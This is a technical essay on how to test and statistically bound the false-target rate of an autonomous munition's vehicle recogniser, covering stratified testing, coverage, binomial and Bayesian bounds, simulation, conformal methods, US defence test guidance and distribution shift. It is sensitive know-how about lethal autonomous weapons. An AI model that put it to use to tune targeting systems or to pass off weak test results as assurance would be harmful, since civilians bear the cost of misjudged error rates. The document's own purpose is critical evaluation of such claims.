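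This matters for a common safety proposal that requires a second munition to confirm each declaration. If errors were independent, both munitions would misjudge 1% of the objects in Jacques's example. With his mixture of kinds, both misjudge 1.45%, or 45% more.

In a more extreme case, all the errors in a single search occur together. Suppose the recogniser always mistakes one lorry model for a tank and makes no other errors, and this model makes up 1% of civilian traffic. If a munition meets a convoy of 20 lorries, all of one randomly chosen model, the chance of any false declaration is 1%, far below the 18% for independent errors. But if the convoy consists of the misidentified model, every munition sent over the road will attack it. The average number of errors is the same whether they are independent or occur together, so a rate per vehicle cannot distinguish the two cases.

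### Writing down the conditions

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that the person who launches an autonomous weapon acts on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the attack. The operating conditions of a bound are a written statement of those assumptions.

Makers of self-driving cars have had to do the same and have a more developed vocabulary for it. They call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), part of a taxonomy for automated mobility, includes among these conditions restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. An international standard (ISO, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of such conditions and a format for writing them down.

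In its vocabulary of automated driving, the British standards body BSI (2023) distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, the area where people will use the system. The target domain may contain conditions outside the design domain. For the example munition, the design domain might be "open country, day or night, no snow, searches of up to 20 square kilometres", while the target domain might be a particular valley with a village at one end.

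The design domain is also specific to one system. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), it changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. A munition with a new camera may therefore need new stated conditions even if its maker has not retrained the recogniser.

A design domain alone is not enough to define an error rate, because it sets only the outer limits, such as no snow, and the rate also depends on how often each condition within those limits occurs. The LOCAAS annex comes closer to what a bound requires. For each of three missions in each of three regions (Southwest Asia, North East Asia and Eastern Europe), the contractor and the government had to describe, among other things, the vehicles that usually accompany the target, the difficulty of the terrain, and how much of the target would be hidden and how often. They also had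 to give statistics for the weather, by theatre and season, and for the density of other objects. Testers can draw test cases at random from such a description.

### Dividing the test into strata

Most testers can't simply draw cases at random from a region, because they would get very few of the rare and difficult ones. They divide the conditions into strata and test each separately. In the example test, the munition flew past 600 different civilian vehicles, with these results:

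| Stratum | Civilian vehicles | False declarations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, day | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Rural, night | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Urban | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

A brochure would print the pooled rate of 1.0%, which is correct for a mix of half rural day, a third rural night and a sixth urban, but does not match the rate in any of the three strata. Over a town with 20 civilian vehicles, an operator who relies on the pooled rate expects an 18% chance of at least one false declaration, whereas the urban rate gives 64%. If two tanks are also present, he expects 10% of declarations to be false, whereas the urban rate gives 36%.

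The pooled figure is so low because the 300 rural vehicles seen by day contributed half of the denominator and no errors. If the testers had flown past another 600 such vehicles without an error, the pooled figure would have fallen to 0.5%, but the munition would have been just as dangerous in towns. Separate figures also let the maker improve the bound honestly by dropping towns from the stated conditions, provided that operators then keep the munition away from towns. That leaves one error in 500 vehicles, or 0.2%.

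Error rates from small strata are imprecise. A repeat of the urban test, which gave five errors in 100 vehicles, could easily give three or eight, so the maker has to state each rate as a bound. Testers can put more vehicles into the strata where they expect errors and then weight the results by how often each stratum occurs in use, although this requires good estimates of those weights.

If the hundred urban encounters had been ten passes over each of ten vans, Jacques's result on repeated errors suggests that they would provide much less information than encounters with a hundred different vehicles. The test should also use examples that the developers have not seen. The LOCAAS programme put a government tester on the test aircraft to collect the data after each flight, and sequestered part of it for later scoring.

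### What coverage measures

Three strata are few, and accidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the US standards institute NIST and Virginia Tech, gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against its background. Neither the truck's colour nor the background would have caused the failure alone.

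Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Suppose the testers record four kinds of terrain, three of light, four of weather, four seasons and eight classes of vehicle. That makes 1,536 combinations, so a test of 600 vehicles leaves most of them untested. But there are only 204 pairs of conditions, such as "fog and tractor" or "town and dusk", and each vehicle covers ten of them. A few dozen well-chosen vehicles can cover all 204. In an illustration from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 9 of 34 valid test cases cover every valid pair.

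Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible pairs of feature values, or of triples and larger groups, that occur at least once in a set of data. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with four animals described by three yes-or-no features. The four animals show 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the coverage is 0.83. One missing pair is having hair but not bearing live young, as in the platypus. A classifier trained on those four animals has seen no example of this pair, and calculating the coverage reveals the gap without running the classifier.

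Some evidence suggests that such gaps matter. Lanus and Freeman report an experiment in which a classifier trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while one trained on the northern images did not get worse in the south. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images covered 98% of the combinations found in the southern ones, while the southern images covered only 88% of those in the north. The experiment compares only one pair of regions, though, and they differ in many other ways.

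Another experiment helps with the choice of strata. Using satellite images of aircraft, the researchers left one combination of conditions at a time out of the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and compared its results on images with and without that combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision (the share of declarations that are correct) and recall (the share of aircraft found). Season affected only recall, and the camera's angle from the vertical had no significant effect on either. The relevant conditions may well differ for a munition that detects lorries from low altitude, but its makers could use the same method to identify them and justify their strata.

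Coverage is a poor substitute for an error rate, however. A single test with a tractor in snow covers the pair "tractor and snow" but gives almost no information about how often the munition attacks tractors in snow. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) notes that test data chosen to cover combinations are not representative, because they are spread roughly evenly over the listed conditions. An error rate computed from such data gives rare combinations too much weight.

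The guarantee also covers only combinations up to the size the testers chose. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures come from interactions of only a few conditions, and predicting how a model behaves when many occur together remains a challenge. *TestifAI* concerns disturbed inputs in general, but the same difficulty applies to a lorry that is muddy, half hidden, seen from above and lit by a fire. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) adds that the way testers split the conditions into factors determines what full coverage guarantees, and that higher coverage of a network's internal activity does not always reveal more defects. It judges a set of tests by the failures they expose.

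How often each combination occurs can also affect performance. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) made some combinations much more common than others in the training data of several simple models. This sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Coverage is therefore most useful for finding untested conditions, and the error rates should come from random samples within strata.

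### How the definitions go wrong

A maker can report a lower error rate by changing the unit it is counted in. Suppose the munition's camera takes ten pictures a second and keeps each lorry in view for five seconds. If one wrong picture is enough to trigger a declaration, an error rate of 1% per lorry becomes 0.02% per picture. The maker can also count every tree and shed as an object that the munition correctly ignored, or measure false attacks per square kilometre in a desert. Jacques notes that a search for a missile launcher in the desert will have a far lower false target attack rate than a search for a command van near a motorway junction. Readers can see through these choices by asking how many false declarations to expect in one search of a named place. They can work this out if the maker publishes the raw counts and describes what each one counts.

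A missing stratum is harder to see. The example test labels its last hundred vehicles simply as urban. If the testers filmed all of them by day, the test covers only three of the four pairs of terrain and light, and the 5% doesn't apply to towns at night. A coverage table shows this gap if someone recorded the time of day, but it can't show a condition that nobody thought to record.

Lanus and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training data contained too few huskies in snow. A tank recogniser could learn to detect ploughed-up mud in the same way. The sign of such a fault would be a pattern in the errors that the strata do not explain. If all five urban errors involved vans with ladders on the roof, the relevant condition would be roof loads, and towns would matter only because more such vans drive there. Someone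 has to look at the pictures of the errors to notice such a pattern.

Other strata are clear in the test data, but operators cannot identify them in advance. Testers can measure exactly how much of a vehicle is hidden by leaves and report one rate for less than 30% and another for more, but no operator can tell which will apply along a road ten kilometres away. The University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, requires a maker to show that the vehicle operates safely in the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to a driver. Lanus and colleagues suggest alerting a human when a system is working in a gap in its coverage. A munition that has lost its radio link cannot alert anyone, so it would have to recognise the change and break off by itself.

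Testers can easily check for this problem by giving several operators the information they would have before a launch and asking each to name the stratum. If the operators disagree with each other or with the test labels, the distinction does not help them, and they should use the rate for the worse stratum. With the example counts, an operator who can't tell whether a village at the edge of the search area will count as urban should plan with a rate of 5%.

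The last difficulty is knowing the correct labels. Testers know which vehicles on a test range are military because they placed them there, but in pictures from a real war they may have to guess whether a pickup truck belongs to a farmer or a militia. Lanus and Freeman observe that human labels are often expensive or unavailable, and that the need for an AI system often implies that no other system can label the data correctly. Colijn and Podar add that definitions and uniforms change during a conflict. An ordinary lorry can become a lawful target because of its cargo and stop being one after it unloads, while looking almost the same.

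With rates this low, a few doubtful labels make a large difference. If two of the six misidentified vehicles were military vehicles of the intended kind, the munition was right about them and its rate is 4 in 598, or 0.7%. If instead all six were civilian, and the testers had also mislabelled as military three civilian vans that the munition declared, the rate is 9 in 603, or 1.5%. Testers can find doubtful labels by having two people label the same pictures independently and seeing where they disagree. They can then report the rate under both readings, but they have to fix the labels before they see what the munition declared, or they will be tempted to settle each doubtful case in its favour. They also have to decide in advance how to count objects that the recogniser identifies correctly but nobody wants to attack, such as a burnt-out tank with children playing on it.

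## Turning test results into a bound

Testers can calculate a bound from the counts alone once they have decided what qualifies as an error, which vehicles are civilian and which strata to report. The standard method assumes that each encounter is an independent random draw from the stated conditions, and in practice this assumption causes far more problems than the arithmetic.

### A test without errors

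In open country by day, the example munition flew past 300 civilian vehicles and declared none of them a target. Its error rate there may still be above zero. A munition that errs on 0.5% of vehicles would pass 300 without a mistake 22% of the time, so this result cannot rule that rate out. A munition that errs on 2% of vehicles would do so in only about one in 430 such tests.

With an error rate of *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To obtain a bound with 95% confidence, testers find the rate at which a clean test has exactly a 5% chance:

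(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a test of 300 encounters has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate is higher, fewer than 5% of 300-encounter tests will have no failures, so testers who follow this rule rarely publish a limit that is too low.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 encounters, the bound is about 1%.

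The same equation, solved for *n*, gives the number of error-free encounters that a claim requires:

| Claimed limit | Encounters at 95% confidence | Encounters at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many encounters, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A state worried that one of the twenty weapons it fields will have a false bound can therefore raise its confidence with fairly little extra testing.

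Many good weapons fail a test that allows no errors. A munition with a true error rate of 1%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing a 149-vehicle test without an error. Most testers therefore plan a longer test and accept a few errors.

### A test with errors

In the rural night stratum the munition made one false declaration in 200 encounters. The reasoning is the same, except that the testers now ask how often a weapon would do this well or better, with one error or none. For an error rate *p* that chance is

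(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹.

If the true failure rate were 2%, the probability of seeing this few failures would be 8.9%, so 2% remains plausible. At a failure rate of 3%, the probability is only 1.6%. It is 5% at a failure rate of 2.3%, which is the bound, although the measured rate was 0.5%.

When testers see *k* errors in *n* encounters, the upper bound is the highest error rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer errors is still at least 5%. This is called the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper-Pearson bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives the same bound for robots. The bound holds with at least the stated confidence however complicated the machine is, because it depends only on the number of trials, the number of failures and the confidence level.

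For the example munition the exact bounds are:

| Stratum | False declarations | Measured rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, day | 0 in 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rural, night | 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Urban | 5 in 100 | 5% | 10.2% |
| All | 6 in 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The maker's 2% claim is the pooled bound of 1.96%, rounded. A seventh error would have raised the bound to 2.2%. Of the three strata, only rural day supports a 2% claim by itself. The munition may well be good enough at night, but 200 encounters are too few to show it.

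Many textbooks add a margin calculated from the bell curve to the measured rate. This gives 8.6% instead of 10.2% for the urban stratum, and 0% for the rural day stratum, although 300 encounters without a failure do not prove that the failure rate is zero. Vincent and colleagues note that most of the common formulas for such intervals do not guarantee their stated confidence. Software may also print a two-sided interval, here 0.4% to 2.2%, whose upper end is a bound with 97.5% confidence.

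Each of the three bounds has 95% confidence, but the chance that all three hold may be as low as 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. For 95% confidence in all three together, the maker needs 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the urban bound to nearly 12%.

### Encounters that resemble each other

Suppose the testers collected the 600 encounters in 60 sorties, with ten looks at vehicles on each. Looks in the same sortie share the same light and weather, and perhaps the same smear on the lens, so errors tend to cluster. The correlation between looks in a sortie measures this clustering, from 0 if the looks are independent to 1 if all ten always end the same way. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.2, a munition that errs on one look has a 21% chance of erring on any other given look in that sortie.

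For *m* looks per sortie and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error count grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 600 looks carry about as much information as 600/2.8, or 214, independent ones. The measured error rate is still 1.0%, equivalent to about 2.1 errors in 214 looks. The binomial formula extends to fractional counts and now gives a bound of about 3%, so the maker can no longer claim the earlier 2.0%.

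Extra looks in the same sorties barely help. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 sorties never count for more than 60/0.2, or 300, independent looks, however many vehicles each sortie passes. Flying 300 sorties with two looks each would give 600 looks that count as 500 independent ones.

The correlation is hard to measure because six errors provide almost no information about how errors cluster. A maker who assumed a correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.2 could publish a bound of 2.2%, and a reviewer would have little data to dispute it. It is safer to count the sorties with errors. If the six errors fell in six different sorties, the munition failed in 6 of 60, and the bound on the share of sorties with a false declaration is 18.8%. If they fell in only two, the bound is 10.1%. These bounds hold however errors cluster within a sortie, but they apply only to sorties with about ten civilian vehicles.

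Vincent and colleagues treat a robot's whole run as one trial. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, likewise warns that frames and correlated actions "do not supply additional independent trials", and that counting whole episodes does not by itself make them independent. For example, two sorties on the same foggy morning are not independent, because the fog affects both.

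### Rates that testing cannot reach

Supporting a claim of at most one false declaration per million vehicles would take about three million error-free encounters. At a hundred encounters a day, that is 82 years of flying. The Patriot's two attacks on coalition aircraft in Iraq showed that some weapons need rates this low.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a civil aviation requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

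They then examined two ways around this. One is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment with a small program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one correction to less than 0.1% after six. Even if this trend continued in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the program would meet the aviation requirement only after 23 corrections, and the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

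The other way is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a device that receives one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. An image recogniser can process three million pictures quickly, but somebody also has to obtain those pictures, independent of each other and in the right mix, and establish what each one shows. Butler and Finelli note that, for software in general, checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

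Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why successive corrections improve reliability less and less. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again. Retraining the example munition after an error raises the same doubt about all the vehicles it used to get right.

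People often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that the limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect and the money available for testing. Tests may support a tighter bound on the probability of failure for a recogniser of still images, which testers can run without flying anything, than for a complete munition.

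If a test cannot show the required rate, designers can add other safeguards so that the software does not need to achieve it. Littlewood and Strigini mention guidelines for British nuclear power stations under which designers assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, and added separate safety mechanisms. An army could similarly confine the munition to roads where few civilians drive, or require an operator to confirm each target.

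### What prior knowledge adds

The methods so far use only the test results. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible error rates, based on what people believed before testing, and updates it with the results. If the analyst starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 encounters without an error, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%.

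The Bayesian figure agrees with the earlier bound, but it is a probability about this munition, which is how most readers interpret a confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini prefer it for that reason, and find the usual reading of a confidence level, which relies on many imaginary repetitions of the test, "rather contrived". But the Bayesian figure depends on the starting belief.

Using one representation of complete ignorance, they find that software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure survives a further time *t* with probability *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 100 hours without failure, the chance of a failure within the next 100 is one half. An analyst who wants to show a typical time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must already believe, before the test begins, that it is close to a million hours.

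Such a belief needs its own evidence, and a good record provides less than one might expect. If a company has built nine recognisers and all nine met their limits, Littlewood and Strigini's corresponding formula gives a probability of 10/11, or 91%, that the tenth will too. This assumes that the tenth resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity between software products.

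Test results from an earlier version of the munition deserve little weight if they conflict with the new test. Suppose the earlier version made two errors in 400 urban encounters and the new one made five in 100. Giving the earlier results full weight makes the total seven errors in 500 and lowers the urban bound from 10.2% to 2.6%. But if the error rate were still 0.5%, five or more errors in 100 encounters would occur in fewer than one test in 5,000. The new version, or the towns it flew over, almost certainly differ from the old. Reporting only the 2.6% bound would hide this conflict, so a reviewer should also ask for the bound from the new test alone.

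Such analyses will still involve expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider it inevitable because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The Bayesian method at least requires the expert to write that judgement down.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight. If the munition makes no error in any of them, the formula gives a bound of 0.01% on its error rate, but that bound applies only to simulated encounters.

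Vincent and colleagues set out the assumptions under which such a bound would also hold for the real machine. The simulator must exactly reproduce the random variation the machine will encounter, and the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution. They checked their formulas on simulated robots, including a running half-cheetah. In each experiment they calculated a bound from 100 runs, allowing it to be wrong 20% of the time, and repeated this 1,000 times. The bounds held at least 80% of the time. Like the munition's frozen recogniser, the simulated robots were deterministic, and only their starting positions varied at random.

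They admit that no simulator is quite exact. If the real failure rate may exceed the simulated one by up to α, the user adds α to the bound. An allowance of one percentage point raises the 0.01% bound to 1.01%.

α has to be estimated from real flights, not from the simulator. The 300 clean rural encounters by day show only that the real rate is below about 1%, which is not precise enough to show that the simulator is accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. In that stratum, 30,000 simulated encounters therefore add almost nothing to the bound from the real ones.

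Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that it then becomes doubtful whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted. Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that they are rare. An engineer can simulate the same lorry under a hundred kinds of light, see where the recogniser fails, and test the real munition in those conditions.

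### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Two newer methods start from a target error rate and adjust the recogniser's threshold to meet it. To use them, testers need a calibration set of labelled examples that the developers did not use for training.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one. For each calibration vehicle, the testers calculate a misfit, for example 1 minus the network's score for the correct label. Suppose nine vehicles have misfits of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81, and the testers want the set to contain the correct label at least 80% of the time. They multiply 9 + 1 by 0.8 to get 8, and take the eighth smallest misfit, 0.55, as the cutoff. For every new vehicle, the software lists each label whose misfit is at most 0.55.

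If the network gives a new vehicle 0.90 for "tank" and 0.08 for "lorry", the misfits are 0.10 and 0.92, and the list contains only "tank". If it gives 0.48 and 0.50, the list contains both labels. A designer could let the munition attack only when the list contains "tank" and nothing else.

The guarantee follows from how the misfits rank. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the nine, its misfit is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is among the eight smallest, in which case the correct label is on the list. Vincent and colleagues note that the method needs only exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information, which is a weaker condition than independence. A bad network produces longer lists but does not weaken the guarantee.

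The 80% applies to all vehicles together, so fewer than 80% of the vehicles listed only as "tank" may be tanks. To limit false declarations directly, testers can calibrate on civilian vehicles alone. With 600 of them and a target of 2%, they multiply 601 by 0.98, round up to 589, and set the threshold at the 589th smallest "tank" score. The next civilian vehicle will then score above the threshold with a probability of at most 12/601, just under 2%.

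Eleven of the 600 calibration vehicles score above this threshold, but a bound of 2% with 95% confidence allows only six errors. The conformal method allows more because its guarantee averages over the choice of calibration vehicles as well as over the next vehicle, so thresholds with low error rates can offset those with high ones. In about 46% of calibrations, the threshold will have a true error rate above 2%. Testers who want 95% confidence in the particular threshold they install must raise it until only six vehicles exceed it. Vincent and colleagues derive a rule of this kind with tools from conformal prediction.

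Conformal risk control extends the idea from yes-or-no errors to losses of varying size. The loss must have a known maximum and must never grow when the testers make the threshold stricter. Suppose the loss is the share of civilian vehicles in a scene that the munition declares as targets, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and the testers have 199 scenes and a target of 2%. They choose the lowest threshold at which

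(sum of the losses + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 0.02.

If the losses add up to 3.6 at a threshold of 0.85, the result is (3.6 + 1)/200, or 2.3%, which is above the 2% limit. If they add up to 2.7 at a threshold of 0.90, the result is (2.7 + 1)/200, or 1.85%, and the testers can use that threshold. The plain average at 0.85 would have been 1.8%, which looks acceptable, but it leaves out the extra 1, the largest possible loss in the next scene. The guarantee is that the expected loss in that scene is at most 2%.

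Both guarantees are averages over situations. In the example test, a sixth of the encounters are urban, so a 2% guarantee could hold even if the error rate in towns were 12%, provided the munition made no errors elsewhere. Testers can calibrate each stratum separately, which requires at least 49 civilian vehicles per stratum for a 2% target. Without further assumptions, however, no method gives a useful guarantee of this kind for every possible vehicle and angle of view.

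### What test offices do

The US Department of Defense has published both rules and advice on testing learned systems. According to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, the instructions and manuals cover what testers must do, and the guidebooks cover how to do it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, which examine a weapon under realistic conditions of use. It focuses on systems trained with labelled examples, like the munition's recogniser, and excludes generative AI for now. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time.

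These are good conditions for a bound, but the manual's procedures prescribe no error rate or confidence level. They call for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and leave the required values to each programme. A reviewer would need the raw counts to calculate a bound from such a test. Testers also need to report results on examples unlike the training data separately, because if they deliberately add many such examples, the pooled error rate no longer applies to the mix the weapon will meet.

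As guidance, the Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in September. The September volume states that departmental regulations require scientific test methods, including properly quantified uncertainty. It recommends designing experiments to get the most information from each trial, testing in stages that build on earlier results, and using Bayesian statistics. It advises that simulation should complement live tests and never replace them. Testers should compare the variability of the two as well as their averages, and should preferably use government-owned simulators so that the developer's goals do not influence the result.

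Staged testing and Bayesian updating require fewer test flights, but they make it harder to state a bound. If testers choose the next trial based on the last result, for example by returning to towns where the munition failed, the trials are no longer a random sample of the operating conditions. The simple binomial formula then gives the wrong bound, and the testers have to model how they chose the trials or set aside a random sample for calculating the final bound.

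The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wants guarantees that rest on more than sampling. Its AI Quantified programme (AIQ), announced in 2024, tests the hypothesis that mathematical theory, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is capable of. The programme aims to move from guarantees for single problems to guarantees for whole classes of problem. For the example munition, a complete guarantee would require a mathematical description of every picture its camera might take of a lorry, which nobody has. More limited theorems are feasible, for instance that no change of brightness up to a certain size alters the output for a given picture.

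### How people misread and misuse the figures

A 95% confidence level describes only the test. It does not mean that 5% of attacks will go wrong, as readers may assume, and it does not show how far the true rate exceeds the limit when the bound is false.

The bound is also easy to misread because it depends on both the weapon's errors and the size of the test. A munition that passed 30 vehicles without error has a bound of 9.5%, close to the 10.2% for one that made five errors in 100. The first may be excellent but lack a proper test, whereas the second almost certainly makes errors in towns. Anyone who compares two weapons needs the counts as well as the bounds.

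A correct formula gives a misleading bound if the maker chooses which results to count after seeing them. Suppose a weapon errs on 5% of vehicles in all conditions, and the testers fly it past 600 vehicles, 30 in each of twenty conditions. By luck, about four conditions will show no errors. If the maker then limits the claim to those four, their 120 error-free encounters give a bound of 2.5%, half the true rate. The maker of the example munition can still drop towns from the stated conditions, but should confirm the new claim with a new test or justify the choice by reasons that existed before the first test. Choosing the confidence level after seeing the results is also misleading. With seven errors in 600 encounters, the maker could still claim "at most 2%" by lowering the confidence level to 91%.

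Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own test. The one with the lowest bound looks best only because its test happened to go well. If developers test ten versions and publish the lowest 95% bound, their confidence in it may be as low as 60%. To restore 95%, each version needs a bound at about 99.5% confidence, which for a limit of 1% takes 525 clean encounters instead of 299.

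Repeating a failed test is the most tempting of these abuses, because good weapons often fail the test. A munition with a true error rate of 1% makes more than six errors in 600 encounters, and so fails to establish the 2% bound, in 39% of tests. Its true rate must be about 0.5% for it to pass 97% of the time. But a munition with a true rate of exactly 2%, which passes a single test only 4.4% of the time, has a 36% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and a report on the successful attempt alone would show no sign of a problem.

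The US manual allows testers to repeat training and checking until the model reaches the required performance. This is normal development, provided the final figure comes from data that wasn't used in the repetitions. If the developers learn the model's score on the independent set each time and retrain in response, the set gradually becomes part of the training, even if they never see a picture from it.

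Adding flights to a test that has just failed is a milder version of the same fault. The bound for the rural night stratum, which had one error in 200 encounters, would fall to 2.0% after another 36 without error. That bound would be valid if the testers had planned 236 encounters from the start. If they instead keep testing until the bound is low enough, the confidence is below 95%.

Testers can check results continually if they use a rule designed for it. Under the rule that Singh analyses, each clean encounter adds a little to a running score and each error subtracts much more. Suppose a test is meant to rule out an error rate of 2%, with a hoped-for rate of 0.5% and a 5% risk of a wrong pass. The score then reaches the passing mark after 198 encounters without an error, and each error adds about 92 encounters. With the example munition's six errors, the testers would need 751 encounters,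 compared with 600 in a test of fixed length, but they could check the score after every flight and stop as soon as it passes.

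## When conditions differ from the test

The bounds so far apply to the conditions the testers sampled. An army will use the munition in other places, perhaps years later, and the roads, weather and traffic there will not match the test exactly. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. It is usually unintended, as when winter comes, the front moves into a town, or farmers start buying old army lorries. An enemy who disguises his vehicles also causes a shift, but he can choose the one the recogniser handles worst, so his case needs separate treatment.

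### A different mix of familiar conditions

In the mildest case, the munition meets the same kinds of vehicles in the same kinds of places, but in other proportions. Half the encounters in the example test were rural by day, a third were rural at night, and a sixth were urban. Suppose the front moves, so that 80% of encounters are urban and 10% fall in each rural stratum. If the error rate within each stratum stays as measured, the expected rate is

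0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 0% = 4.05%.

The munition is unchanged, but it now errs on about 4.1% of civilian vehicles instead of 1.0%. In a search over 20 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one false declaration rises from 18% to 56%.

This calculation is an example of reweighting. It can also be done by weighting each test encounter by its stratum's share of encounters in use divided by its share in the test. An urban encounter gets a weight of 4.8, a rural night encounter 0.3, and a rural day encounter 0.2. The five urban errors then count as 24 and the night error as 0.3, and 24.3 errors in 600 encounters is again 4.05%. One more urban error in the test would have raised the estimate by 0.8 percentage points, so it depends heavily on a handful of events.

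A careful maker also reweights the bounds. At 95% joint confidence across the three strata, the upper limits are 1.4% for rural day, 3.0% for rural night and 11.9% for urban. Weighted by the new mix, they give an overall limit of 9.9%, compared with the 2.0% the maker first claimed. Five in six test encounters were in the countryside, where the munition now seldom flies.

Reweighting needs no new flights, but it works only if every kind of encounter in use also occurred in the test, the error rate within each kind has stayed the same, and we know the new proportion of each kind.

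### Familiar objects that look different

Sometimes the vehicles themselves look different. Lorries may have snow on their roofs, or metal cages against drones. A person still recognises a lorry, but the network may not, because it computes its answer from the pixels and its developers never trained it on such pictures.

Suppose the test contained no snow, but 5% of civilian vehicles are covered in it when the weapon is used. The rate for the other 95% is still 1%. The test results are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100% for the snow-covered ones, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%. Reweighting can't narrow this range, because the testers have no snow encounters to weight.

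### Vehicles whose status has changed

A vehicle can also look exactly as it did in the test but have a different legal status. The correct answer for the same sensor data then changes, as it does with the changing uniforms and definitions that Colijn and Podar mention. For the example munition, the most dangerous change of this kind would be civilians driving military-type vehicles. A demining charity might buy an old tracked carrier, or villagers might use an abandoned one to pull a plough.

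Suppose the munition declares such a vehicle a target 90% of the time, as it does with tanks. If 2% of civilian vehicles are now of military type, the false declaration rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.8%.

The rate has nearly tripled even though the recogniser has done what its developers trained it to do. A share of 1.1%, or about one civilian vehicle in ninety, is enough to push the rate above 2%. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs would not help, since each picture looks like a familiar military vehicle.

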